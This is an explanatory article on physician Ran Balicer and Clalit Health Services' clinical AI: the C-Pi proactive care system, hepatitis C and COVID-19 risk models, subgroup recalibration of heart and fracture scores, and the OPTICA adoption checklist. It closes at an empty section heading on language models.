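# Ran Balicer on AI in health care and the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI

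## Balicer's career and Clalit's use of AI to start care early

Ran Balicer is an Israeli physician and public health researcher who works on artificial intelligence (AI) in health care. He is Chief Innovation Officer and Deputy Director-General of Clalit Health Services, Israel's largest health organisation, which insures and treats its roughly five million members. He and his colleagues there build programs that search medical records for patients likely to fall ill, so that a doctor can call them in before they ask for help. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed him to the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that later proposed how countries should govern AI together.

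Balicer worked on planning for epidemics before he turned to AI. He earned a medical degree at Tel Aviv University, then a master's degree in public health and a doctorate in health systems management at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev. His doctoral thesis, which Ben-Gurion University lists under 2007, was on how a country should prepare for an influenza pandemic. In 2010 he founded the Clalit Research Institute, which has fewer than a hundred people, many of them clinicians with further training in data science. During the COVID-19 pandemic he chaired the expert team that advised Israel's government. He is now also a full professor at Ben-Gurion University, where he heads the health side of its AI initiative. Colleagues, above all Noa Dagan, led much of the research he presents in public. Dagan led the work on hepatitis C described below.

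### Why Clalit can do this work

Clalit began in 1911 as a mutual aid society and belonged to the Histadrut, Israel's labour federation, until a national insurance law separated the two in 1995. Every Israeli now belongs to one of four non-profit health funds, and slightly over half belong to Clalit. In an interview with The Jerusalem Post in about 2023, Balicer said that Clalit owns and runs 14 medical centres and more than 1,500 primary care clinics. Clalit therefore holds records of its members' blood tests, prescriptions, scans and hospital stays, and it has kept them in linked electronic form since the mid-1990s. Technology Networks' profile *Clalit Research Institute* describes a database with 20 years of medical history from close to seven million patients.

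Predicting illness requires records like these. To identify who is likely to develop kidney disease, a program has to compare the records of people who developed it with those of people who did not, including records from years when all of them still seemed well. A hospital that sees a patient only once does not have that history.

The way the state pays Clalit also affects its incentive to prevent illness. Israel's government funds each health fund in proportion to its membership, as Dadon, Mimouni and colleagues explain in *Economic Analysis of National Program for Hepatitis C Elimination, Israel, 2023* (2024). This is capitation, a payment per person regardless of how much care that person uses. Where insurers pay for each procedure instead, a hospital earns money from treating a hip fracture but nothing when someone prevents one. Balicer often makes this argument. In a May 2026 conference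 interview, published by Calcalist as *AI will save the humane aspects of medicine, not replace it*, he blamed the slow spread of prevention on people who profit from the present system and urged other countries to adopt a system like Israel's.

Capitation pays a fund for each enrolled member, though Balicer described it in that interview as a reward for patients' health. His argument is still a good one, because a fund benefits indirectly when its members are healthy and cost less to treat. A fund can also save money by withholding expensive care. Competition should limit this, since members can switch funds on several dates each year. But when a member switches, the new fund benefits from the old fund's preventive care. The incentive therefore works best when members stay, and Balicer says the vast majority of Clalit's members stay for life.

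### Risk models and language models

Balicer objects when people discuss AI in medicine as if it were one technology. A risk prediction model uses a patient's records to estimate the probability of a specific outcome, such as death or a fracture. Researchers can later check these estimates against what happened. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns from text and answers in ordinary language, and it can state false things fluently.

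In *Responsible AI-driven healthcare*, an opinion piece from around the turn of 2026, Balicer wrote that Clalit had from the beginning preferred machine learning methods that avoid the fabrications of generative AI. Some of these methods are old. In *Our predictive algorithms close 250,000+ care gaps monthly*, an ICT&Health interview published on 1 June 2026, he recalled that in 2010 his group spoke of data mining and logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Clalit added more complex methods later, and he advises other health systems to start with simple equations too.

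The distinction is sound but only partly reassuring. A risk model cannot invent a court case or a drug trial, but it can give a whole group of patients the wrong risk estimate, and a doctor who sees only that estimate can't easily notice the error. Clalit is also moving into conversational AI. In November 2026, i24NEWS's *With Google funding, a multilingual AI assistant will improve access to care* (2026) reported plans for a voice assistant to help members reach health services, a very different job from recommending treatment.

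### From a blood test to a change of drug

Clalit uses the term proactive care when the health system starts care because a model or rule flags a patient, before the patient asks for help. Its main tool for this is C-Pi (Clalit Proactive and Preventative Intervention), now also called AI PRO. Clalit's Research Institute supplied the prediction models, leading clinicians set out what to do for each condition, and the digital division put both into the electronic record that family doctors already use. AmCham Israel's *Healthcare Committee Meets Dr. Doron Netzer, CTO, Clalit HMO* (2023) dates the launch for family doctors to 2023, but Balicer told The Jerusalem Post at about that time that Clalit had used the platform for two and a half years.

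C-Pi ranks each doctor's patients by risk, so that the doctor knows whom to call first, and it proposes an action for each. Balicer usually explains it with a kidney test. In the version he gave to ICT&Health, the steps run as follows:

1. A patient with diabetes has a routine blood test. The result shows an eGFR below 30. The eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate) is a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, and a value this low means that they work poorly.
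2. The same night, the system goes through the patient's whole record. It finds the low value, and it finds that the patient takes a diabetes drug that is no longer suitable for someone with such kidneys.
3. The system sends the doctor a message that points to likely chronic kidney disease, advises a change of drug and suggests alternatives.
4. The doctor reviews the advice and accepts or rejects it.
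5. If the doctor accepts, the patient automatically receives a text message. It explains that the doctor used AI to review the record and asks the patient to come in.
6. At the visit the doctor explains the proposed change, and the patient can start the new treatment.

Balicer said that without the system, the doctor might open the result three days later and not remember which drug the patient takes. This example does not require prediction, because a fixed rule that compares a laboratory value with a list of drugs would identify the same patient. C-Pi uses prediction for other tasks, such as choosing whom to call first about fractures, heart disease or a flu vaccination.

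The doctor's decision in the fourth step is ethically important. In May 2024, the Israeli Medical Association's *The Use of New Technologies such as Artificial Intelligence* objected to an algorithm that added a hepatitis C test to a patient's next blood draw at an Israeli health fund, which it did not name. The patient did not know, and the doctor could not approve or cancel the test. The association accepted that such tests can save lives but still called the practice unethical. Under C-Pi, as Balicer describes it, the doctor decides and the patient is told before anything changes. Clalit also sets aside paid hours each week for doctors to do this work, because the recommendations would otherwise add to their workload.

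C-Pi's effect on patients' health is much less clear than how it works, because no published study appears to compare patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors do not. Netzer (2023), head of medicine in Clalit's community division, presented it as the division's flagship innovation in *CPi -Clalit Proactive and Preventative Intervention*. An article that The Jerusalem Post published in collaboration with Clalit lists diabetes, high blood pressure, obesity and osteoporosis among the conditions C-Pi covers.

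Balicer told The Jerusalem Post that Clalit's targeted work had cut hospital admissions for complications of influenza by over 40%. In Ben-Gurion University's *The Doctor of the Future Is Already Here*, he said that doctors working with AI had improved outcomes "in hundreds of thousands of cases". He named no comparison group for either claim, and the influenza claim needs one because admissions vary from winter to winter. Evidence on patient outcomes is limited elsewhere too. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* covered 11 studies, only five of which reported patient-level outcomes.

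### The hepatitis C model and the "100-fold" figure

There is a proper study for one disease, hepatitis C. The virus can stay in the body for years without symptoms and then cause cirrhosis or liver cancer. Drugs now cure nearly everyone who completes treatment, so the difficulty is finding the carriers.

In Calcalist's *Prof. Ran Balicer*, an interview from early 2026, Balicer said that Clalit used to screen 50,000 people a year and find 38 carriers, which is 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. When Clalit tested 500 people whom the model had picked out, it again found 38, which is 7.6%, or about one in 13. The second rate is 100 times the first. Balicer rounds the two rates to one in a thousand and one in ten.

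ynet Global's *WHO highlights Clalit AI safety model as global healthcare benchmark* (2026) gives nearly the same numbers from a World Health Organization report on AI in European health systems, with "dozens" of carriers in the mass screening. Jewish News' *WHO names Israeli healthcare AI model among the world's leading approaches* attributes the 100-fold figure to Clalit, so its appearance in coverage of the WHO report is not independent confirmation.

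Dagan and colleagues published the underlying research in the journal NEJM AI. 2 Minute Medicine's *Incorporation of a machine learning model in hepatitis C virus screening* reports that they trained the model on 492,290 people aged 18 to 79 whose hepatitis C status Clalit already knew. The model used each person's background, health behaviour, earlier diagnoses and laboratory values. The best version combined many small decision trees and scored 0.95 on a standard measure of ranking, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen carrier a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-carrier 95% of the time. Logistic regression, a simpler method, did nearly as well, scoring 0.92.

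The researchers then applied the model to 1,570,296 members who were due for screening between August 2021 and November 2022, and selected the 2,226 with the highest predicted risk. 2 Minute Medicine's *Machine learning model demonstrates superior screening efficiency for hepatitis C virus carriers* reports the results by risk group. In the highest group, the model flagged 677 people, of whom 164 agreed to a test. About 20.1% of those tested had antibodies, a sign of past or present infection, and an estimated 76.9% of these had an active infection. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 15.5% of those tested who were carriers, or one for every 6.5 tests.

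The comparison group was 53,403 people whom Clalit screened under the US Preventive Services Task Force criteria, which recommend one test for all adults aged 18 to 79. Clalit found one carrier for every 1,029 tests in this group. The table compares these results with those of Israel's national programme, which Dadon and colleagues evaluated.

| Who was tested | Active infections per 100 tests | Tests per carrier |
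|---|---|---|
| Model, highest 0.1% of risk | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| Model, next 0.1% | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| Model, next 0.1% | 6.3 | 15.9 |
| Comparison group, broad screening | 0.1 | 1,029 |
| National programme, known risk groups | 2.4 | 41 |

Across all three of the model's groups, finding a carrier took about 10 tests, and dividing 1,029 by 10 again gives the 100-fold improvement. For the highest group alone, the improvement is 158-fold.

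The size of the model's advantage depends on the comparison, however, and broad screening of adults is about the least efficient method available. The national programme instead tested people who had emigrated from countries where the virus is common, and people in other known risk groups, such as those who had a blood transfusion before 1992. It found 13,379 active infections among 555,083 people tested. The model is about four times as efficient as that approach, but the comparison is rough, since the populations differ and the national figures include people whom doctors had tested earlier because of signs such as raised liver enzymes. In Clalit's own study, the model had probably already removed many of the people at highest risk from the comparison group, which would make broad screening look less efficient than it is.

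A high yield per test also does not show how many carriers the model missed. On the older records, testing the 5% of people at highest risk would have found 67.6% of carriers. The outreach went to only about 0.14% of eligible members, so it must have missed many more. Three-quarters of the people in the highest risk group did not take the test. If infection was as common among them as among those who did, about 80 carriers in that group went undetected, compared with about 25 found.

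In the United States, *Hepatitis C Screening in Emergency Departments* (2025) randomly assigned 147,498 patient visits at three hospitals to either untargeted testing, offered to everyone, or targeted testing, offered only to patients with risk factors. Targeted testing found one carrier in every 40 tests and untargeted testing one in every 64, but untargeted testing found more carriers in total, 154 against 115. Fewer than 10% of the newly diagnosed patients in either group reached a confirmed cure. Care after diagnosis is much better in Israel, where 80% of the people with active infections in the national programme started treatment. Even so, the published comparison for Clalit's model concerns finding carriers, not curing them.

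### Counting adopted recommendations

The figure Clalit and Balicer cite most often for C-Pi as a whole is the number of recommendations that doctors adopt. In his opinion piece around the turn of 2026, Balicer said it was more than 100,000 a month. In May 2026 he told Calcalist it was 200,000, and on 1 June ICT&Health quoted him as saying it was more than 250,000. All three figures come from Balicer, who did not explain the rise. It could reflect more doctors using C-Pi, more conditions covered or a greater willingness to accept the advice.

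His wording also varies. In the early 2026 interview with Calcalist, he said that Clalit had "generated" 100,000 recommendations in January and that a doctor had reviewed each one and decided whether to accept it. If so, doctors probably adopted fewer than 100,000 that month. The share they reject would show how far they trust the advice and how closely they read it. Around 2023, Balicer spoke of nine million recommendations for 350,000 patients with diabetes, about 26 for each patient, but he did not say how many recommendations doctors had accepted.

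Even an exact count of adoptions would measure only what doctors do. In the kidney example, the doctor approves the recommendation before the patient has come in, and the patient may never come, may decline the new drug or may stop taking it after a month. The count also includes changes that would have happened without C-Pi. A doctor who opened the blood test three days later might well have switched the drug then, in which case C-Pi spared the patient three days on the wrong medicine.

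## Predicting COVID-19 risk and correcting models for patient groups

C-Pi uses risk estimates to rank patients on a doctor's list. A single patient's outcome can't show whether an estimate was accurate, because either outcome is consistent with, say, a 10% risk of a fracture. Researchers therefore test a model on thousands of patients whose outcomes they know. Noam Barda and Noa Dagan led much of Clalit's published work of this kind, with Balicer as a co-author.

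Calibration and discrimination are two of the usual measures of a model as a whole. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a thousand patients a 10% risk, about a hundred of them should have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), on which the hepatitis C model scored 0.95. The AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

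Two more measures apply once a health system picks a risk threshold and flags everyone above it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but usually lowers positive predictive value, because the model flags more people who will not have the outcome.

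A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, give the example of a heart attack model whose predictions are all 20 times too low. The AUROC would not change, since dividing every risk by 20 keeps patients in the same order. But a patient with a true risk of 40% would hear it was 2% and might go without preventive treatment.

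### A COVID-19 model built without COVID-19 patients

Clalit began using a model of the risk of dying from COVID-19 around mid-March 2020, just before the first death from the disease in Israel. Researchers normally train such a model on the records of people who had the disease, but none were available in Israel or in public. Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) instead trained a model on a related illness for which Clalit had plenty of data, then adjusted its predictions to fit death rates reported from China, as they describe in *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*.

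The researchers counted members as having the related illness, severe respiratory infection, if they went into hospital with pneumonia, another respiratory infection, sepsis or influenza in the year from June 2018. They assumed that people prone to these illnesses would also be prone to severe COVID-19.

To choose the model's inputs, the researchers automatically searched about 15,000 items from the records of a million members. Clinicians reviewed the 30 most informative items, kept those that made medical sense and added conditions that early reports had linked to severe COVID-19. The resulting 24 inputs included age, earlier hospital stays and several blood tests. The researchers then trained and tested the final version on another 1,050,000 members over the age of 10, of whom 11,718 had a severe respiratory infection. Its AUROC for predicting this outcome was 0.820.

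The model could now rank Clalit's members by risk, but its percentages were for a different disease. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention had published the share of COVID-19 patients who died in each age group and, separately, in each sex. The rate for men depended partly on how old the male patients in China were, so the researchers first used a simple linear formula to adjust the rates to Israel's mix of ages and sexes. They call this step coarse and warn that it could cause significant bias if two populations differ enough.

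### How the correction works

For the adjustment itself they borrowed a method from research on fairness. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, had introduced multicalibration, which adjusts a finished model's predictions until they are calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. Clalit's version works as follows:

1. Take one group, such as everyone aged 60 to 69, and compare the mean of its predictions with the group's target death rate.
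2. If the gap is too large, shift the prediction of every member of the group to close it.
3. Go on to the next group, such as all men. Some men are in their sixties, so this shift also moves the mean of the group just corrected.
4. Keep going through the groups until every mean is within 1% of its target.

The following invented example has equal numbers of older men, older women and younger men. The two overlapping groups to correct are older people, with a target mean of 10%, and men, with a target mean of 9%. The procedure stops when both means are within one percentage point of their targets.

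| Step | Older men | Older women | Younger men | Mean, older people | Mean, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6% | 4% | 1% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Raise older people by 5 points | 11% | 9% | 1% | 10% | 6% |
| Raise men by 3 points | 14% | 9% | 4% | 11.5% | 9% |
| Lower older people by 1.5 points | 12.5% | 7.5% | 4% | 10% | 8.25% |

Raising the men's predictions pushed the older people's mean too high, so the procedure had to adjust the older people's predictions again. Two people of the same sex and age group always receive the same shifts, so their order by predicted risk does not change. The Chinese figures set the general level of risk for women in their seventies, and Clalit's own records determine which of those women are at higher risk.

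Matching group means, which researchers call multiaccuracy, is weaker than full multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' definition of multicalibration requires that, among members of a group who share the same predicted risk, the true average risk is close to that prediction. This must hold at every level of predicted risk and in every group in the chosen collection. If everyone in a group has a true risk of 10%, and a model predicts 2% for half of them and 18% for the other half, the group's mean is exactly right even though every individual prediction is wrong. Clalit could aim only for multiaccuracy in March 2020, because the Chinese report did not follow individual patients. Clalit's researchers had also planned to correct for other illnesses, such as diabetes, but dropped this because they doubted the quality of the Chinese data on them.

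### The test on 4,179 patients

Once enough Clalit members had caught the virus, Barda and colleagues tested the model on all 4,179 who had been diagnosed by 16 April 2020. By the end of follow-up on 16 July, 143 had died. The model's AUROC was 0.943. Without the correction, the predicted risks would have been much too low for COVID-19. The correction brought them far closer to the observed death rates.

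The researchers compared the model with the criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC counted people as high-risk if they were 65 or older, lived in a nursing home or had any one of a list of conditions, such as diabetes or severe obesity. The table's counts for the model and the CDC criteria are approximate because they come from rounded percentages. The last row is an extra comparison, calculated from the ages of the study's patients.

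| Who counts as high-risk | Patients flagged | Deaths among them | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, risk of 10% or more | 334 | 102 | 71% | 30% |
| Model, risk of 5% or more | 627 | 126 | 88% | 20% |
| CDC criteria | 1,672 | 140 | 98% | 8% |
| Everyone aged 70 or over | 562 | 117 | 82% | 21% |

The CDC criteria flagged about 14 more of the people who died than the model did at the 5% threshold, but they also flagged over a thousand more people overall, about 75 for each additional death. The better choice depends on what the health system offers the people flagged. A text message costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to send it widely. Nurses' phone calls and hospital beds are scarce, so the shorter list is more useful for allocating them. Unlike a fixed list of criteria, a model also lets a health system move the threshold as its resources change.

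The CDC criteria are easy to beat, however. Age alone does nearly as well as the model, because 138 of the 143 people who died were 60 or older. Flagging 627 people by age, meaning everyone over 70 plus 65 people in their sixties, would have caught about 120 deaths, compared with the model's 126. The model is still better, and it can identify a sick 55-year-old whom an age rule would miss, but much of its high AUROC is due to COVID-19 deaths being mostly among older people.

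Clalit used the scores for prevention. About 4.3% of members over the age of 10 had a predicted risk of at least 10%, and their care providers phoned them to explain the danger and the importance of social distancing. Another 6.7% had a risk between 5% and 10%. Both groups received a text message. Clalit also used the scores, along with symptoms and possible exposure, to decide whom to test first. To decide where to treat a patient, a doctor first judged whether the patient could stay out of hospital, and then looked up the patient's risk group. If the risk was 10% or more, the doctor reconsidered admission. Patients between 5% and 10% could stay at home with more frequent checks.

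Barda and colleagues measured the scores' accuracy, but not whether the calls or closer follow-up saved lives. If so, the test would slightly understate the model's accuracy, since some correctly flagged patients would have survived because they were flagged.

The researchers say their most important limitation was that nobody could test the predictions when Clalit started using them, so a poor model could have entered use at a critical time. Clinicians checked beforehand whether the predictions made sense, which the researchers describe as only a partial safeguard. The decision to use the model was still reasonable, because the calls carried little risk, the alternative was a cruder rule, and doctors made their own judgement before consulting the score. Using an untested model to deny someone a hospital bed would be harder to defend.

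### Correcting heart and fracture scores

In the COVID-19 model, the fairness method served mainly to adapt a model to a new disease. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) used it for its original purpose in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*. They examined the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate the risk of a heart attack or stroke, and FRAX, which estimates the risk of a fracture from weak bones. Doctors use both scores in many countries. They applied the first to 1,021,041 patients and the second to 1,116,324, and compared the predictions with what later happened.

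They then divided the patients into groups by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. One group might be immigrant women in their sixties who belonged to a particular ethnic group and lived in a poor area. For each group they calculated calibration-in-the-large, the ratio between average observed and average predicted risk, which equals 1 when the two agree.

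After an adjustment to local rates, the ratio across all patients was almost perfect, at 1.01 for the heart score and 0.99 for the fracture score, but it varied widely between groups. In an earlier conference version, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), the heart score's ratio was above 1.49 in a fifth of the groups and below 0.81 in another fifth. Errors of this size affect treatment. If a group's true risk is 1.5 times its predicted risk, a patient with a score of 6% has a true risk of 9%, and a doctor who prescribes a drug from 7.5% upwards will wrongly leave that patient untreated.

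After the correction, the middle three-fifths of the groups had ratios between 0.97 and 1.07 for the heart score, and between 0.95 and 1.03 for the fracture score. Neither score's AUROC fell. In the journal version, Barda and colleagues report that the variance of the ratio across groups fell by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. Because variance is a squared quantity, these figures are larger than the falls in standard deviation, which were about 89% and 76%.

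Calibration is only one idea of fairness. Another, called equalized odds, requires a model to make errors at the same rate in every group. When the true risk differs between groups, a model generally can't satisfy both. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another, where it rains on 80% of days in the first and 20% in the second. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but on days that stayed dry, the predicted chance of rain was still 80% in the first city and only 20% in the second. Calibration seems the better choice for medicine, because guidelines often recommend treatment above a certain level of risk. Agata Foryciarz and colleagues at Stanford University compared the two approaches for disease risk models, and Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reports that recalibrating by group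 matched treatment guidelines better overall.

### Does the correction work elsewhere?

All the patients in the 2021 study came from Clalit, though the researchers held back 30% of them to test the algorithm. In *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, a review of 16 studies, Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had checked the result at an independent institution or on an independent dataset. They also note that the smallest group had 5,000 patients. This minimum protects against chance errors, but it leaves out small minorities, for whom scores may well be least accurate.

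*Same Hospital, Different Outcome*, an Israeli study of stroke patients, shows why a limit is necessary. Its model, fitted to 487 patients, predicted about 25 deaths among Jewish patients, where 31 occurred, and about 16 among Arab patients, where 10 occurred. These gaps could reflect a real difference in calibration between the groups, but with so few deaths they could also be mostly chance, and an algorithm that corrected for them might make the next predictions worse.

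Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), including Balicer and Dagan, tested whether a correction still works when the patient population changes, in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*. There was theoretical reason to expect that it might, because *Universal adaptability* by Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) had linked multicalibration to valid estimates in populations absent from a model's training data. Kapash's team corrected models by matching group means and then applied them to different patients. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other simulated migration. On average, the correction reduced the mean calibration error across groups by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7% in the new populations. This is good evidence that the benefit isn't confined to the patients used for the correction, though it comes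 from the same research group.

Two independent teams found smaller benefits. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025), Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues applied multicalibration to models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. They used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to another. Average calibration error in groups defined by race, ethnicity and gender together fell by 22.3% at the first hospital and 28.3% at the second, with almost no change in AUROC. Correcting for each trait separately reduced the error by only 11.3% and 22.6%, which supports Clalit's choice to combine traits.

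In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, mostly from outside medicine. On tabular data, simple neural networks were already well calibrated, and the algorithms did not improve calibration for the worst-off group. The results also depended heavily on the algorithms' settings, and older, simpler methods sometimes did nearly as well.

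These findings are more consistent than they seem. The heart and fracture scores in the 2021 study were developed on other populations, so they had a lot of error to remove when Clalit applied them to Israelis. A model trained from the start on Clalit's own records may have much less. The correction is therefore most useful for scores developed elsewhere, and a health system should measure calibration in its patient groups before assuming it needs a correction.

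### Where recalibration can mislead

Swaminathan and colleagues object to recalibrating a model without asking why it was wrong. They imagine a model of cancer recurrence built at Hospital A that gives inaccurate risks at Hospital B, because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. Hospital B could recalibrate the model to make the risks look right. But if it is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the original model will soon be correct, and the recalibrated version will harm patients.

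They also describe a real prostate cancer model that used family history from a research study. The study recorded every affected relative, while ordinary clinics tended to note only the serious cases, so a recorded family history meant a higher risk in a clinic than in the study. Anyone who knows this can fix the model wherever clinics record family history that way, whereas a purely numerical correction has to be repeated at each site.

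The objection applies to Clalit's method, which makes the same adjustment whatever the cause of the error. Barda's team did offer a general explanation, that scores tend to be inaccurate for groups with few members in the original data, but a doctor could not use this to work out why a particular group's risk was wrong. The objection is a reason to investigate the cause and repeat the correction regularly, but known errors should still be corrected in the meantime, because patients whose risk is understated can't wait for a full explanation. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that recalibration would help in many cases.

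Biased records are a more serious problem, because the algorithm treats recorded outcomes as the truth. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two groups develop heart disease, but doctors diagnose it in only 6% of one group because its members see a doctor less often. Recalibration would lower that group's predictions to 6%. The model would then appear fair, but a system such as C-Pi would move those patients down the list, and doctors would find even fewer of their illnesses. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not address unfair data. The COVID-19 model is fairly safe from this problem because deaths rarely go unrecorded, but it could affect predictions of spinal fractures, many of which are never diagnosed.

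In the United States, this concern has become a dispute about FRAX, which adjusts fracture risk there for race and ethnicity. A task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research recommended scores without the adjustment. It noted that women from minority groups are less likely to have a bone scan or receive treatment, and that race and ethnicity reflect a mix of social, economic and environmental factors. The International Osteoporosis Foundation (2024) replied with a position paper defending the adjustment.

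Clalit's method is in effect consistent with the foundation's position, since correcting a score by ethnic group amounts to adding ethnicity to the formula. The method also includes socioeconomic status and immigration history, which partly addresses the task force's concern, because ethnicity no longer has to stand in for poverty. Neither choice solves the problem of missing diagnoses. To solve it, a health system would have to examine a sample of patients from each group equally thoroughly and compare the results with its records. Clalit's later checklist for AI products, OPTICA, includes checks for bias.

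### Pandemic advice, vaccines and early warning

During the pandemic, Balicer chaired the expert panel that made recommendations to ministers, who took the decisions. Meanwhile, his colleagues at Clalit were producing evidence on the same questions. Balicer co-wrote *A score-based risk model for predicting severe COVID-19 infection* with Dagan, Barda and others. It proposed a simpler risk score that members of the public could use as countries came out of lockdown. His two roles gave the panel quick access to good data, but they also meant he was advising on research from his own institute.

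The best-known of Clalit's pandemic studies measured how well the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine worked outside a clinical trial. Dagan and colleagues published it in the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2021, with Balicer as senior author. They matched 596,618 newly vaccinated members one to one with unvaccinated members who were similar in age, sex, neighbourhood, number of illnesses and other traits. From seven days after the second dose, the vaccine was 94% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, close to the 95% in Pfizer's randomised trial.

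People chose whether to be vaccinated, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people could have differed in how careful they were. To check, the researchers compared infections in the two groups in the first days after the first dose, before the vaccine could have had an effect, and found similar rates. The study covered only about six weeks, from 20 December 2020 to 1 February 2021, so it could not show how long protection lasted.

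In June 2026, Clalit joined PANDAI (European Pandemics AI Observatory), a European project to detect and manage future pandemics with AI. Wood (2026), in *Israeli health care giant chosen for landmark project*, lists the University of Oxford and the World Health Organization among the partners and puts the budget at £7 million. The main funder is Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Clalit will join European AI research project tackling pandemics after COVID*, the platform will connect health systems across Europe so that officials can spot signs of an outbreak sooner, and Clalit will contribute data and its experience of running both clinics and hospitals. Doron Netzer, a co-author of the 2020 COVID-19 model, and Eytan Wirtheim, Clalit's chief executive, spoke for Clalit at the announcement.

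## How Balicer thinks medical AI should be checked and governed

A well-calibrated model can still be a bad choice for a health system if doctors don't need it, its data arrives too late, or nobody notices when it stops working. Clalit checks for these problems with OPTICA (Organizational PerspecTIve Checklist for AI solutions adoption), which Noa Dagan and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2024. Balicer presents it as Clalit's response to the dangers of medical AI, including some that a checklist may be unable to reveal.

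### How OPTICA works

OPTICA has 13 chapters and up to 77 items, depending on which apply to the product. It covers four areas: clinical fit, data, development and performance, and deployment and monitoring. Five kinds of staff answer the items, from a clinical expert to the person responsible for the organisation's AI infrastructure. Some answers depend on others, and this sets the order of the chapters.

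Suppose a foreign company offers Clalit a program that examines photographs of the retina and flags people with diabetes who need to see an eye doctor. The product, its figures and the questions below are invented to illustrate the four areas.

1. **Clinical fit.** A clinical expert asks what problem the program would solve. Many members with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and a nurse could photograph their eyes during an ordinary visit. If nearly everyone already had the examination, the review could end here.
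2. **Data.** Staff who know Clalit's equipment find that the company trained the program on pictures from one type of camera, while half of Clalit's clinics use another.
3. **Development and performance.** Data scientists read the company's study, then run the program on Clalit's own photographs from both cameras. They compare its flags with eye doctors' diagnoses, overall and in separate patient groups.
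4. **Deployment and monitoring.** The infrastructure manager works out how a flag will reach the family doctor. The team also decides what to measure after launch and which results would make Clalit switch the program off.

The data scientists can't choose test photographs until the clinical expert has defined the patients, and nobody can plan eye appointments without knowing how many people the program will flag.

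The third step is necessary even if a regulator abroad has approved the program, because that regulator has no way of knowing how common the disease is at Clalit or how many eye doctors are available. Suppose the company tested the program on 1,000 patients, of whom 300 had eye disease. It flagged 270 of them, along with 70 of the 700 patients without the disease, so 79% of its flags were correct. If only 50 in 1,000 Clalit patients have the disease, a program with the same error rates would flag 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, and only 32% of its flags would be correct. Clalit would need about three eye appointments to find each patient with the disease, compared with fewer than 1.3 in the company's study.

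Real products have failed in this way. *The Economics of Diagnostic Safety* (Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), cites a tool that a national vendor built into electronic health records in the United States to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers found that it missed almost 70% of the patients whom clinical teams had identified.

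A product that works well at first can also get worse, so OPTICA requires monitoring after launch. Clalit uses a platform from the Israeli company Aidoc to run imaging algorithms from several vendors. According to ynet Global, one lesson from that project was to recheck the algorithms after every equipment upgrade, because a new scanner can change the images they receive.

### The WHO report and the missing test

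In August 2026, ynet Global reported that a World Health Organization report on AI in European health systems had presented OPTICA as one of four leading approaches. The report contains eleven case studies, three of them from Israel. It appears to be *Bridging theory and practice*, which WHO/Europe's *Data and digital health* page lists as the final product of a working group in its Strategic Partners' Initiative. People from government, private companies, universities and civil society attended the initiative's first meeting, according to WHO/Europe's *Report on the inaugural meeting of the Strategic Partners’ Initiative* (2024).

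This recognition is useful, and other health systems can learn from the checklist. But ynet Global's headline goes too far in calling OPTICA a "global healthcare benchmark". OPTICA appears in a working group's collection of examples, which is not a WHO standard and does not certify the products that Clalit has approved. Balicer also has ties to WHO as a senior adviser to its European office, according to *AI in healthcare*, CHIP's page for one of his talks.

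No published study appears to show that using OPTICA helps a health system find faults it would otherwise miss. Clalit could provide some evidence by publishing how many products it has reviewed, how many it rejected or changed, and which problems appeared only after launch. A stronger test would be to give several teams the same products with faults planted in them, have half the teams use OPTICA, and compare how many faults each team finds.

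Clalit also judges products it may have built itself. Dagan, for example, led both the hepatitis C work and the paper on OPTICA. The people who built a model know its weaknesses best, but they also have reasons to want it approved. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2024), a comparable American tool, is intended first for self-review and then for reporting to an independent reviewer. Clalit could also report to an independent reviewer, at least for its own products.

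### Do language models carry hidden values?

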